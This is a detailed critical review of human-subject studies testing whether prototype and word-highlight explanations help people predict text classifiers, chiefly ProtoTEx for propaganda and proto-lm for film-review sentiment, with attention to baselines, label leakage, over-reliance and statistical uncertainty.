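This time the nearest prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director for working around his screenplay's "sappier elements", and no input word passed the threshold for importance. The model may have connected "bittersweet" with "sappier", or it may have responded to the generally approving tone. A reader who favoured the first explanation might expect a "teary" film to remain similar to the prototype and so predict the wrong answer. Even a reader who chose the right explanation would not know how close the original was to a negative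 prototype, which the reader needs to know to predict whether an edit will change the model's classification.

The other methods had different problems with this review. Anchor's rule was that a sentence containing "bittersweet" gets a positive verdict, which doesn't cover sentences without the word. LIME gave very small weights to all five words it listed, including the three that the edit had changed, so it wrongly suggested that the edit would make little difference. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish features that are sufficient for a verdict from features that are necessary for it. They also want explanations to show which similarities between examples matter to the decision.

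### Ratings and understanding

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The researchers told them to disregard whether the prediction was right. Prototype explanations for film reviews averaged 4.45, with a 95% interval of about 3.4 to 5.5. LIME averaged 4.78 and Composite 4.47, so prototypes came third of the five methods. On income records, prototypes came last, at 4.20.

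Hase and Bansal examined 640 answers from the second round of the counterfactual test on film reviews to see whether people could tell which explanations were useful. If they could, participants should have been more likely to answer correctly after giving an explanation a high rating. The estimated effect of moving from a rating of 4 to 5 ranged from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

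This interval includes zero, so the data don't establish a link, but they don't rule out an important one either. If each extra rating point added 5.2 percentage points, accuracy would be about 21 points higher with explanations rated 6 than with those rated 2, more than twice the largest gain from prototypes. The researchers would have needed a narrow interval around zero to show that ratings were useless as a guide, and they acknowledge that they have not ruled out an association.

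The analysis also combined all five methods, so the pattern for prototype ratings might differ from the average. It related ratings to whether an answer was correct, not to whether the explanation had changed the answer. A participant might rate an explanation poorly and still answer correctly because the question was easy.

A later experiment found a clearer conflict between how useful people rated explanations and how well they then predicted the model. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used the four-phase forward test with 36 students and a model that decided whether a person or a machine had written a text. Students rated LIME as the most useful of three methods, but their accuracy at predicting the detector fell significantly, from 74.1% to 64.4%, after they saw its explanations. SHAP, which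 also scores the importance of words, received lower ratings, and accuracy rose slightly from 75.5% to 77.8%, though that could be chance. Different students saw each method, and Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes it hard to separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity with the texts.

### Memory, artificial sentences and small samples

Some participants told Hase and Bansal they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 explanations. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, argue that hiding explanations during the test makes the model's behaviour too hard to learn, so people fall back on what they already believe. They left the explanations visible in their own reading comprehension experiment, where one model had learned to answer with the first appearance in the passage of the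 question's last word. People without explanations predicted this model's answers correctly 16% of the time. Highlighting the ten most influential words raised this to 58% or 69%, depending on the method.

The improvement is impressive, but the highlights may have revealed the answer. González and colleagues argue that limiting them to ten words controls for this, although ten words still leave far fewer candidates than a whole passage. Showing explanations risks leaking the label, and hiding them strains participants' memory. Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test partly avoids both problems because participants can see an explanation for a different version of the text.

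Other studies also tried to make learning easier, but explanations did not clearly improve forward prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), 30 crowdworkers saw 40 explained film reviews, compared with Hase and Bansal's 16, and predicted the model's output on 20 new ones. The model had misclassified half the reviews. The explanations did not clearly help. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, reduced the memory problem by putting a test question after every two training examples. Their 173 participants tried to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. None of the explanations significantly improved their predictions, even though participants could edit the training reviews and watch the model's output change.

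Arora and colleagues also asked those participants to edit reviews to make the model less confident. One group had seen a list of words that a simpler imitation of the model associated with each class. With the explanations no longer visible, this group flipped 31.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. A poor score on forward prediction therefore doesn't prove that people learned nothing, because they can know which words influence a model without being able to combine that knowledge into a correct prediction.

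Hase and Bansal also concede that their edited film reviews often look unnatural, with phrases such as "devoid events". They included such sentences because a model will produce some output for any input, but performance on them may not carry over to changes that people would make. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that language models gave for their own answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but the gain depended strongly on how the researchers had changed the questions. The 9.53-point gain for prototypes may similarly depend on the automatic word swaps.

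The intervals are wide partly because everyone using the same dataset saw the same inputs. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but each additional participant adds less information than one who answers new questions. Hase and Bansal's calculation allows for variation in both people and inputs, but with only a few people per condition, it may still understate the uncertainty. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) reused the four-phase test and also found large differences between participants, both in their initial accuracy and in how much explanations helped.

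For film reviews, the prototype gain was 3.68 points, with a margin of error of 9.67 points. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so a gain of this size would reach statistical significance only with about seven times as many responses, or roughly 1,500, from a correspondingly larger set of people and reviews.

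## ProtoTEx, first study: do similar examples help people recognise propaganda?

Hase and Bansal measured what people learned about a classifier from explanations. Propaganda is hard to recognise, so similar sentences from the training data might also help people recognise it themselves. Das and colleagues tested this with ProtoTEx, their prototype classifier for news sentences. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences contained propaganda, with and without seeing examples from the classifier. A second study used the same sentences but asked people to predict the classifier's output.

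### Nineteen prototypes for propaganda and one for everything else

ProtoTEx uses BART-large, a pretrained language model, as its encoder and compares each sentence with 20 prototypes. Nineteen represent propaganda, and one "negative prototype" represents sentences without it. Training alternates between moving the prototypes and adjusting the encoder. Both steps treat the two classes separately, which makes the sentences without propaganda gather around the negative prototype.

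ProtoTEx reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, the same as BART-large without prototypes. The F1 score for a class combines precision (the share of sentences assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's sentences that the model finds), and macro-F1 is the average over the classes. ProtoTEx scored 0.85 on sentences without propaganda and 0.64 on propaganda. These scores imply about 0.89 correctly identified propaganda sentences and 2.83 correctly cleared sentences for every error, which gives an accuracy of about 79% (3.72/4.72). Always answering "no propaganda" would be right about 65% of the time.

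An explanation consists of five training sentences, one for each of the five prototypes that most influenced the model's prediction. In an early version, these sentences would have been nearly the same for every input. Das and colleagues listed the five training sentences closest to each of the 20 prototypes and found only 17 different sentences among the 100 entries. Rescaling the distances raised the number of different sentences to 88.

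Only one prototype is negative, so at least four of the five displayed examples must represent propaganda prototypes, even when the verdict is "no propaganda". Those examples are probably propaganda, because in the validation data the sentences without propaganda were always closest to the negative prototype. Someone reading a sentence that the classifier had correctly labelled "no propaganda" would therefore see four or five pieces of propaganda next to it. The reader couldn't tell from the examples alone whether they counted for or against the verdict.

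In a published example, the input describes a scandal that "has set off a feeding frenzy" among internet sleuths. One of the examples displayed with it mentions Americans who see an investigation as a witch hunt. Both sentences use a loaded metaphor about a political scandal, and a reader who noticed this might learn what to look for. The paper highlights the relevant phrases, but participants saw no highlights, so they had to find the resemblance themselves.

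### Twenty sentences and four conditions

Das and colleagues chose 20 sentences from the test set: five propaganda sentences that the classifier had caught (true positives), five that it had missed (false negatives), five harmless sentences that it had cleared (true negatives) and five that it had flagged (false positives). The classifier was therefore right on half of them, and the researchers told participants this to discourage them from trusting it too much.

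The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, paid about $10 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. To keep the task manageable, they gave participants definitions and examples of only four kinds of propaganda: appeal to authority, exaggeration or minimisation, loaded language, and doubt. The displayed examples could illustrate other kinds. In the feeding-frenzy example, two of the three published sentences are labelled name calling, which is not one of the four.

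There were four conditions:

- the sentence alone (the baseline)
- the sentence with five randomly chosen training sentences
- the sentence with ProtoTEx's five displayed examples
- the sentence with the displayed examples and the classifier's verdict

Participants answered "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "I have no idea". A participant choosing at random among these five options would be right 40% of the time, because two of them count as correct for any sentence. One who guessed but never chose "I have no idea" would average 50%.

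The two ProtoTEx studies collected 540 responses in total. Das and colleagues don't report how many people took part or how the responses were divided among the conditions. They note that 540 exceeds the 70 needed for adequate statistical power, a figure they take from a guide to eye-tracking research. But the number of responses a study needs depends on the size of the effect and on how many people gave them. Even if all 540 came from this study, with 135 independent responses per condition, a score of 59% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

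### Random examples made people less accurate

Participants were right 59% of the time without help, but only 44% of the time with random examples. The random examples may have misled them, or participants may have chosen "I have no idea" more often. The paper doesn't report how often they chose that answer in this task.

This makes the random-example control easy to beat. Das and colleagues correctly conclude that their explanations can improve performance compared with random examples, but participants did better with no examples than with random ones. The random examples also differed from ProtoTEx's both in how similar they were to the input and in how many contained propaganda. About 35% of the sentences in the dataset contain propaganda, so five random ones would include fewer than two on average, while ProtoTEx's displays probably contained at least four. Using random propaganda sentences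 as the control would have better tested whether similarity to the input matters.

Participants' accuracy with ProtoTEx's examples depended on whether the classifier was right. On sentences it got wrong, participants who saw only the examples were right 38% of the time, and those who also saw the classifier's verdict were right 26%. On sentences it got right, both groups beat the baseline, and the group that saw verdicts reached 84%.

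### How accurate the classifier has to be

Das and colleagues also report results for a classifier with 75% accuracy, which they simulated afterwards. They resampled the participants' answers so that three-quarters came from sentences the classifier had got right and a quarter from sentences it had got wrong.

Apart from sampling noise, this puts the results on a straight line between the two extremes. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, the expected accuracy of people who see the verdict and the examples is

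$$H(a) = 0.84a + 0.26(1-a) = 0.26 + 0.58a$$

Help starts to beat no help when $H(a)$ reaches 0.59:

$$a = \frac{0.59 - 0.26}{0.58} \approx 0.57$$

So the classifier has to be correct more than about 57% of the time for its help to benefit people. The table compares the formula with the reported results.

| Classifier's accuracy | Expected human accuracy with verdict and examples | Reported | No help |
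|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 26% | 59% |
| 50% | 55% | below the no-help result | 59% |
| 75% | 69.5% | 67% | 59% |
| 79% (estimate for the full test set) | 72% | not reported | 59% |
| 100% | 84% | 84% | 59% |

The 57% figure is very uncertain. Even with 135 independent answers per condition, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 39% to 75%.

With a classifier that is 79% accurate, people would gain about 13 percentage points from the help but would still be less accurate than the classifier alone. According to the formula, people with help outperform both the classifier alone and people alone only when the classifier's accuracy is between 57% and 62%. Above that range, people would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict from the classifier.

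The estimate for the full test set also assumes that people respond to the classifier's verdicts there as they did in the study. They may respond differently, because half of the correct verdicts in the study were on propaganda, compared with about a quarter in the test set. People might also trust a 75% accurate classifier more than the one in the study, which participants expected to be wrong half the time. That would make them more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

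### Following the classifier, or finding the same sentences hard

A simple model of over-reliance fits the results well. Suppose that participants copy the verdict in a share $f$ of their answers and otherwise answer as they would have without help, with 59% accuracy. When the classifier is right, copying always gives the correct answer:

$$f + 0.59(1-f) = 0.84 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.61$$

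When it is wrong, copying never does:

$$0.59(1-f) = 0.26 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 0.56$$

The two estimates are close, so people who copied nearly 60% of the verdicts, whether right or wrong, would produce almost exactly the reported results. If that is what happened, the examples did little to help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants also followed the classifier despite being warned that it was wrong half the time, an accuracy at which its verdicts on these sentences contained no information.

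But the sentences that the classifier got wrong may also have been harder for people, as seemed to be true in Hase and Bansal's tasks, judging by their baseline scores. Das and colleagues report a 59% baseline for all 20 sentences, but no separate baselines for those the classifier got right and wrong. Suppose that people without help scored 69% on the sentences it got right and 49% on the others. The help would then have added 15 points on the first group and taken away 23 on the second, and the break-even accuracy would be 23/38, or about 61%. If the unaided scores were 79% and 39%, the break-even accuracy would be 72%, not far below ProtoTEx's actual accuracy. In that case the examples without the verdict would have done almost no harm, because the 38% that people scored with them on the second group is close to the 39% they would have scored unaided.

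Separate baseline scores for the two groups of sentences would settle this, and the researchers could calculate them from the answers they already have. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about educational tutoring, reports an equivalent baseline for the questions that its AI got wrong. People without AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on these questions than people who saw the suggestions. Both groups of people answered the same questions, so difficulty could not explain the difference. The task was different, but the result makes it more likely that ProtoTEx's wrong verdicts also caused some of the mistakes.

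One comparison within the ProtoTEx study avoids the problem too. Two groups saw the same sentences and examples, but only one also saw the classifier's verdicts. That group did 12 points worse when the classifier was wrong, which is consistent with over-reliance. But with at most about 67 answers per group, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly −4 to 28 points, so it could be due to chance.

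The study also had no group that saw the verdict without the examples, so we can't tell whether the 84% came from the examples or from knowing the classifier's verdict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) included such a group in an experiment with explanations written by a language model. People followed the AI's predictions significantly more often when they came with a neutral explanation, but explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. If similar examples work the same way, they could make people more willing to accept a verdict without helping them judge it.

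### The claim in the abstract

Das and colleagues ran their experiment with a classifier that was right half the time, and people did worse with ProtoTEx's examples than with no help. Their abstract says that prototype-based explanations "help non-experts to better recognize propaganda in online news", but the improvement appears only after the answers are reweighted towards sentences that the classifier got right.

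Reweighting is reasonable because the researchers deliberately chose a sample on which ProtoTEx performed much worse than usual. But the evidence that examples help on their own is weaker than the evidence that examples and verdicts help together. For a classifier with 75% accuracy, the paper mentions only the group that also saw verdicts as beating the baseline. It reports a gain from examples alone only for a classifier that is always right.

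Das and colleagues are more careful later in the paper. They write that the usefulness of the explanations depends on the model's accuracy. In the conclusion, they call the experiment a pilot study and say that the explanations can improve performance "provided sufficient model accuracy". This fits the results much better than the abstract does, although readers can't tell how much accuracy is sufficient without the missing baseline scores.

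### Explanations for disinformation

A larger experiment on a related task included a group that saw the AI's rating without an explanation. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate how truthful eight news items were. Participants rated each item once on their own and again after seeing the AI's rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written justification.

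The study used no actual AI system. The researchers chose the ratings themselves and made two of the eight wrong on purpose. They added the highlights by hand and based the justifications on material from fact-checking websites, so the explanations represented what an ideal system might produce. The study can therefore show how people respond to good explanations, but not whether explanations are faithful to a model, because no model produced them.

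| Who judged the news items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated AI alone | 75% |
| Crowdworkers alone | 73% |
| Crowdworkers with AI | 82% |
| Journalists alone | 88% |
| Journalists with AI | 89% |

In the study by Schmitt and colleagues, crowdworkers with AI help did better than crowdworkers alone or the AI alone. In the simulated 75% condition of the ProtoTEx study, people with help scored 67%, below the classifier. Differences in design may explain part of this. Schmitt and colleagues used clearly true or clearly false stories for the AI's two wrong ratings, which made those mistakes easier to spot. Their participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less likely to copy it.

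The 82% combines all three groups, including the one without explanations, so it doesn't measure what explanations added. In the group given written justifications, the difference between crowdworkers and journalists was not significant (p = 0.32), and Schmitt and colleagues argue from this that the justifications brought crowdworkers close to the level of journalists. But the difference was not significant in the group without explanations either (p = 0.06), and with only eight to ten journalists per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

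The effect on trust was clearer. Crowdworkers trusted the system significantly more when it gave either kind of explanation, although every version was right on six of the eight items. People agreed with the system less when it was wrong, but crowdworkers still went along with the wrong ratings more often than journalists did. The researchers warn that written justifications especially led to over-reliance. The system was wrong on only two news items, so the size of the effect could be quite different with other mistakes.

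In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same recruitment figures and the same three versions of the system. They are more cautious about the benefits, concluding that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance. Median accuracy was higher with written justifications, but accuracy also varied more from person to person.

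### Newer studies of propaganda explanations

Since ProtoTEx, researchers have mostly moved from similar examples to explanations written by language models. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension in which GPT-4o highlights possible propaganda and can explain the technique or provide background information. They recruited 506 people through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and divided them into five groups. Three groups read one article with a version of the tool and then a second article without it. The other two read only the second article, one after reading an overview of propaganda techniques.

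People who had used the tool felt more aware of propaganda, but they were not significantly better at identifying propagandistic statements. They also reported thinking more critically while they had the tool, but this fell again on the next article. Hoferer and colleagues think participants used the tool as a "crutch" instead of learning to analyse the text themselves. The comparison is imperfect because people read different articles with and without the tool, and using it made them spend more effort on the text. Still, people felt more aware without performing significantly better, which is a good reason to test performance directly.

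In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026), a language model writes out its reasoning before it marks the propaganda in an article, and 25 rounds of refinement keep the versions that lead to better detection. Eleven lay readers and nine experts rated 20 pieces of reasoning from before and after refinement, without knowing which was which. The share of "good" ratings rose from 15% to 67% for clarity, and from 0% to 83% for sticking to the correct propaganda technique. The experts had also annotated the dataset, so they may have favoured reasoning that matched their own definitions. The refined explanations are evidently more plausible, but the study did not test whether they help people recognise propaganda.

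The most encouraging result comes from a training exercise in *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*, which showed people annotated manipulative passages and gave them guidance on how to analyse similar ones. This improved people's ability to identify both propaganda and the techniques it used, and it worked equally well whether the annotations were attributed to AI or to experts. Either the annotations or the guidance could be responsible for the improvement. ProtoTEx's participants had definitions of four techniques, but the examples they saw didn't mark the manipulative words. An easy test would be to add the highlights that Das and colleagues used in their own paper and see whether the examples then help people recognise propaganda.

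## ProtoTEx, second study: can people predict the classifier's verdict?

In the first study, examples could help people recognise propaganda even if people learned nothing about ProtoTEx from them. Das and colleagues therefore ran a second task with the same 20 sentences, in which people predicted the classifier's verdict. Those who saw ProtoTEx's examples were right 50% of the time, compared with 43.3% for those who saw random training sentences. The researchers conclude that the explanations help non-experts understand and predict the model. But the difference is small, and it arises because people with random examples more often said they had no idea.

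### What participants saw

Participants saw five training sentences, but not the classifier's verdict, and chose one of the five answers used in the first study. One group saw the sentences that ProtoTEx had displayed in the first study, and the other saw random ones.

The paper doesn't state whether participants also saw the sentence that the classifier had judged. Its description of this task mentions only the five examples, but participants probably did see the sentence, because every condition in the first study included it and the second study reused one set of examples from that study. This matters most for the random group, because five random examples contain no information about the verdict. People in that group could only guess unless they saw the sentence, in which case they could judge it themselves and hope that the classifier agreed.

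No group saw the sentence without examples, so, as in the first study, doing better with ProtoTEx's examples than with random ones doesn't show that ProtoTEx's examples are better than none.

### Where the seven points came from

Das and colleagues report percentages but no counts for this task, so the counts below are inferred from the percentages. Among people who saw ProtoTEx's examples, 3.33% of answers were "no idea" when the classifier was right and 13.3% when it was wrong. These match 1 in 30 and 4 in 30, which together make 5 in 60, or the 8% that the paper gives for the whole group. The random group's figures also fit 60 responses, but 120 responses per group would fit equally well.

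| Answers | ProtoTEx's examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 (50%) | 26 (43.3%) |
| Wrong | 25 (42%) | 20 (33.3%) |
| "I have no idea" | 5 (8%) | 14 (23.3%) |
| Correct, as a share of actual predictions | 30 of 55 (55%) | 26 of 46 (57%) |

The group with ProtoTEx's examples made nine more predictions than the group with random examples. It got four more right and five more wrong, about what coin tosses would produce. The scoring counts "no idea" as a failure, so a group can raise its score just by guessing more often. Among people who made a prediction, those with random examples did slightly better. The percentages alone show this, whatever the sample size.

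This comparison may be a little unfair to ProtoTEx. If people shown random examples gave up mainly on the hardest sentences, their remaining predictions were on easier ones, and the other group's 55% would be more impressive than it looks. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by making participants answer every question.

### The score for knowing nothing

The paper compares its results with a chance level of 40%, the expected score of someone who picks at random among all five options and so answers "no idea" a fifth of the time. A score of 50% looks like a modest success by comparison.

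But several strategies that require no knowledge of the classifier also score 50%. In the balanced sample, the classifier labeled ten sentences "propaganda" and the other ten "no propaganda", so someone who gave the same answer every time, whether "probably" or "probably not", would be right on half of them.

Knowing what propaganda is doesn't help either. Suppose that a participant always gives an opinion, that it is correct with probability $q$, and that this probability is the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. The participant agrees with a correct verdict with probability $q$ and with an incorrect one with probability $1-q$. The expected score is

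$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for any value of $q$. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, people can beat this if they share some of the classifier's mistakes, but they don't learn that from the explanations.

A fairer benchmark is the score each group would get if people kept their "no idea" answers and tossed a coin for the rest. That score is 46% with ProtoTEx's examples and 38% with random ones. The actual scores were higher by about four points with ProtoTEx's examples and five with random ones, so relative to this benchmark the random group again did as well or slightly better.

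### The margin of error

Even without these problems, the study would be too small to show that ProtoTEx's examples improve prediction. With 60 independent responses per group, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{60} + \frac{0.433 \times 0.567}{60}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. The difference between the groups was 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −11 to +24. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or moderate harm.

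This conclusion doesn't depend on the inferred sample size. Even if all 540 responses from the two ProtoTEx studies had come from this task, with 270 in each group, the interval would still include zero (about −2 to +15).

The evidence on "no idea" answers is stronger. The gap is 15 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 28, so people probably felt more able to answer when they saw ProtoTEx's examples. However, this interval is valid only if the responses are independent. The 60 responses, three per sentence, could have come from as few as three people who each answered all 20 questions. In that case, one hesitant participant in the random group could account for the whole gap of nine answers.

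The study therefore gives some evidence that ProtoTEx's examples make people more willing to predict the classifier's verdict, but it does not prove that their predictions are better.

### When the classifier was wrong

Participants who saw ProtoTEx's examples predicted 57% of the classifier's correct verdicts and 43% of its incorrect ones. The inferred counts are 17 of 30 and 13 of 30. The 95% interval for the difference is about −12 to +38 points, so the difference could also be due to chance.

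If the difference is real, the simplest explanation is that people said whether they themselves thought the sentence was propaganda, instead of predicting the classifier's verdict. In the first study, people without any help judged 59% of the sentences correctly. If they had been equally accurate on both halves of the sample and had given the same answers here, they would have matched 59% of the classifier's correct verdicts and at most 41% of its incorrect ones. The reported figures, 57% and 43%, are close to these.

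The classifier's incorrect verdicts are the best test of whether people understood it, because people can't predict them just by knowing the right answer. Participants predicted these verdicts correctly in 13 of 26 answers, excluding four "no idea" answers.

In the first study, people who saw the same examples judged only 38% of these misclassified sentences correctly, so up to 62% of their answers matched the classifier's mistakes, even though nobody had asked them to predict its verdict. In the second study, people were trying to predict the verdict and matched it 43% of the time. The two figures may not conflict, because the samples are small and some of the 62% were probably "no idea" answers. But there is no sign that people used the examples to anticipate the classifier's mistakes.

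### Four propaganda sentences for a "no propaganda" verdict

ProtoTEx has 19 prototypes for propaganda and one for everything else, so at least four of the five examples it displays must come from the propaganda prototypes, whatever the verdict. The paper doesn't discuss this consequence of the design, and its published example of an explanation is for a sentence that the classifier had flagged as propaganda.

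The code that Das and colleagues released is consistent with this inference. It picks the prototypes nearest to the input without restricting them to the predicted class. For a "no propaganda" verdict, the display would normally contain one harmless sentence, for the negative prototype, and four propaganda sentences. For a "propaganda" verdict, it would contain four or five propaganda sentences, so the two displays would differ by at most one sentence.

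A participant who knew this could predict "no propaganda" whenever any of the five sentences was harmless. That might work well when the classifier was right. It is less clear what the displays looked like when it was wrong. The paper's finding that harmless sentences were always closest to the negative prototype may not cover misclassified sentences, because the released code excludes them by default from this kind of comparison. The paper doesn't mention telling participants about the negative prototype.

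Without that knowledge, a participant would naturally go with the majority. Four or five of the displayed sentences are propaganda, so the participant would predict "propaganda" every time and score 50%. With random examples, the participant would usually predict "harmless", because most sentences in the dataset are harmless and roughly three-quarters of random sets of five would have a harmless majority. This would also score 50% on average, because random examples are unrelated to the classifier's verdict.

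This could explain why the two groups' predictions were about equally accurate despite such different displays, and also the "no idea" answers. Four or five manipulative sentences suggest an answer much more strongly than a random mixture does, so ProtoTEx's examples could have made people more confident without giving them useful information.

The published results can't show whether people relied on the majority. They are split by whether the classifier's verdict was correct, but each half contains five "propaganda" and five "no propaganda" verdicts, so someone who always predicted "propaganda" would score 50% on both. Splitting the same answers by verdict would show whether people did this, because they would have done very well on "propaganda" verdicts and very badly on the others.

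### Ranking the prototypes differently

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out a related problem in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models*. ProtoTEx is supposed to display its most influential prototypes, but it ranks them only by how near they are to the input and ignores their weights in the final layer.

They also note that the final layer allows negative weights, so the model can choose a class because the input doesn't seem to belong to another class. For example, ProtoTEx might classify a sentence as non-propaganda largely because it is far from the propaganda prototypes. The display would then present four propaganda sentences as similar examples, although the verdict was based largely on how little the input resembled propaganda. A reader cannot tell this from the five sentences.

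Koulogeorge and colleagues propose ranking prototypes by their contribution to the predicted class (similarity multiplied by weight) and removing the negative weights. They tested this on a version of ProtoTEx whose prototypes don't belong to fixed classes, so it didn't have the propaganda classifier's 19-to-1 split. In that classifier, a better ranking could change which propaganda sentences people see, but any five prototypes would still include at least four from the propaganda side.

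Das and colleagues used a negative prototype because without one, the classifier could recognise harmless sentences only by their distance from the propaganda prototypes. Adding one also slightly improved classification in a simpler version of the model. They could keep it and still change the display, for instance by showing five training sentences close to the negative prototype whenever it determines the verdict. People would then see clearly different examples for the two verdicts and would probably predict them much better. But they could do so just by checking whether the examples were propaganda, without comparing them with the input. Because of this label leakage, a high score would be weak evidence that people understood why the classifier had reached its verdict.

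## proto-lm: high prediction scores on film reviews and what produced them

ProtoTEx displayed nearly the same mix of sentences whatever its verdict, and people who made a prediction were right about as often as if they had guessed. A year later, Xie and colleagues built another prototype classifier, proto-lm, and reported that crowdworkers could predict 90% of its verdicts on film reviews. This is the highest prediction score for any prototype classifier discussed so far, but participants could have reached it by copying the labels printed next to the displayed examples or by reading the review.

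### Hundreds of prototypes per class

proto-lm places a layer of prototypes on top of a pretrained language model, which serves as its encoder. It divides the prototypes equally among the classes. Xie and colleagues tried totals from 100 to 1,400 and found that accuracy stopped improving much after about 1,000.

During training, each text pulls some prototypes of its own class closer and pushes some prototypes of the other classes away. The setting $K$ controls how many prototypes each text moves. Higher values made the model slightly more accurate but also left more prototypes sharing the same nearest training text, so readers would see less variety.

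The program picks each prototype's displayed example from the training texts of that prototype's class, so a positive prototype always gets a positive review. Training also pushes prototypes of the wrong class away from each text. When the model classifies a review as positive, the five prototypes nearest to it will therefore usually be positive too.

The human study used two tasks, SST-2 and QNLI. In SST-2, the model classifies sentences and phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. In QNLI, it predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The best versions of proto-lm reached 97.0% accuracy on SST-2 and 94.6% on QNLI, almost the same as the language models without prototypes.

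### Four conditions and three rival methods

Xie and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk and accepted only those with an approval rate of at least 99% on earlier tasks. They paid $0.20 per task, which they estimate at $24 an hour, so a task took about 30 seconds. Three workers judged 50 examples from each dataset in four conditions:

- the text alone
- the text with randomly chosen prototypes
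- the text with the five most similar prototypes
- the text with those five prototypes and the model's output

The researchers recorded how often workers matched the model's output and how often they gave the correct answer. They used the random prototypes as the baseline and concluded that the real ones helped people predict the model more.

Workers who saw the model's output as well as the five prototypes gave slightly fewer correct answers than those who saw only the prototypes. Xie and colleagues suggest that the workers who saw the output copied the model's mistakes. They may have, but a model with 97% accuracy makes only one or two mistakes in 50 reviews, so copying could explain only a small drop. Workers who did not see the output could also infer most of the model's verdicts from the prototypes' labels.

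The researchers then compared prototypes with three methods that highlight important words. One was LIME, which Hase and Bansal had also tested. The other two were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Integrated Gradients scores each word by adding up how strongly the output responds to it as the input changes from a blank text to the real one. Guided Backprop traces the output back through the network to the words and keeps only the signals that increase the output. The table shows how often workers matched the model's decision.

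| Explanation | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| proto-lm's prototypes | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| LIME | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| Guided Backprop | 78.0% | 88.0% |
| Random prototypes | 42.3% | 48.7% |

Prototypes came first on both tasks, but their lead over LIME was small. On film reviews, they scored 90.0% and LIME scored 87.3%. If three workers each judged 50 examples, that is a difference of four judgements out of 150 (135 and 131). Some of the other percentages, such as 42.3%, can't come from 150 judgements, but all ten fit 300. The study may therefore have been twice as large as described, which would make the difference eight judgements.

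Neither 150 nor 300 judgements per method is enough to establish a lead. If the judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +10 percentage points with 150, and from about −2 to +8 with 300. They weren't fully independent, because several workers judged each review and each worker may have judged many. Guided Backprop's 12-point deficit on film reviews is harder to attribute to chance, but it was only 4 points behind on QNLI.

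### Five labels that give away the answer

The paper reproduces one of the forms that workers filled in for the prototype condition. Workers read that a model had classified the film review "could easily be called the best Korean film of 2002" by matching it with five others that it rated as very similar. They had to answer the question "What was the model's decision?"

The five matched reviews were all favourable, and under each one the form stated its sentiment:

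| Matched review | Printed label |
|---|---|
| impresses as a skillfully assembled, highly polished and professional adaptation | positive |
| the film's intimate camera work | positive |
| of masterpiece | positive |
| this intricately structured and well-realized drama | positive |
| utterly absorbing | positive |

Someone who couldn't read English could answer this question by copying the word that appears five times. This is a clear case of label leakage, which Hase and Bansal designed their test to prevent three years earlier.

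The sentences add little. "Of masterpiece" and "the film's intimate camera work" share little with the review except approval. A worker who studied them would learn that the model groups favourable phrases together, as one would expect of any sentiment classifier.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict a classifier's outputs and measures how much explanations improve its accuracy. It avoids free-text explanations, which could leak the predicted label, and uses only explanations built from parts of the input, on the grounds that these add no information. But highlighting can still leak the label if its colour depends on the class. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the word-highlighting methods marked positive words in green and negative words in red, with darker shades for stronger sentiment, so a mostly green review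 suggests a positive label. The worker still has to weigh the colours against each other, which isn't necessary with five identical labels.

### Different questions for different methods

Workers who saw LIME, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop explanations answered a different question. They had to choose "the primary sentiment that is expressed" by the review and pay close attention to the highlighted words, though the instructions warned that they might not agree with the colours. They were therefore judging the review's sentiment themselves, with help from the highlights, while workers in the prototype condition were predicting the model's output.

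Xie and colleagues nevertheless scored both groups by how often they matched the model. If proto-lm classifies a negative review as positive, a worker on the highlighting form who follows the instructions and correctly answers "negative" loses a point, while a worker on the prototype form who copies five positive labels gains a point.

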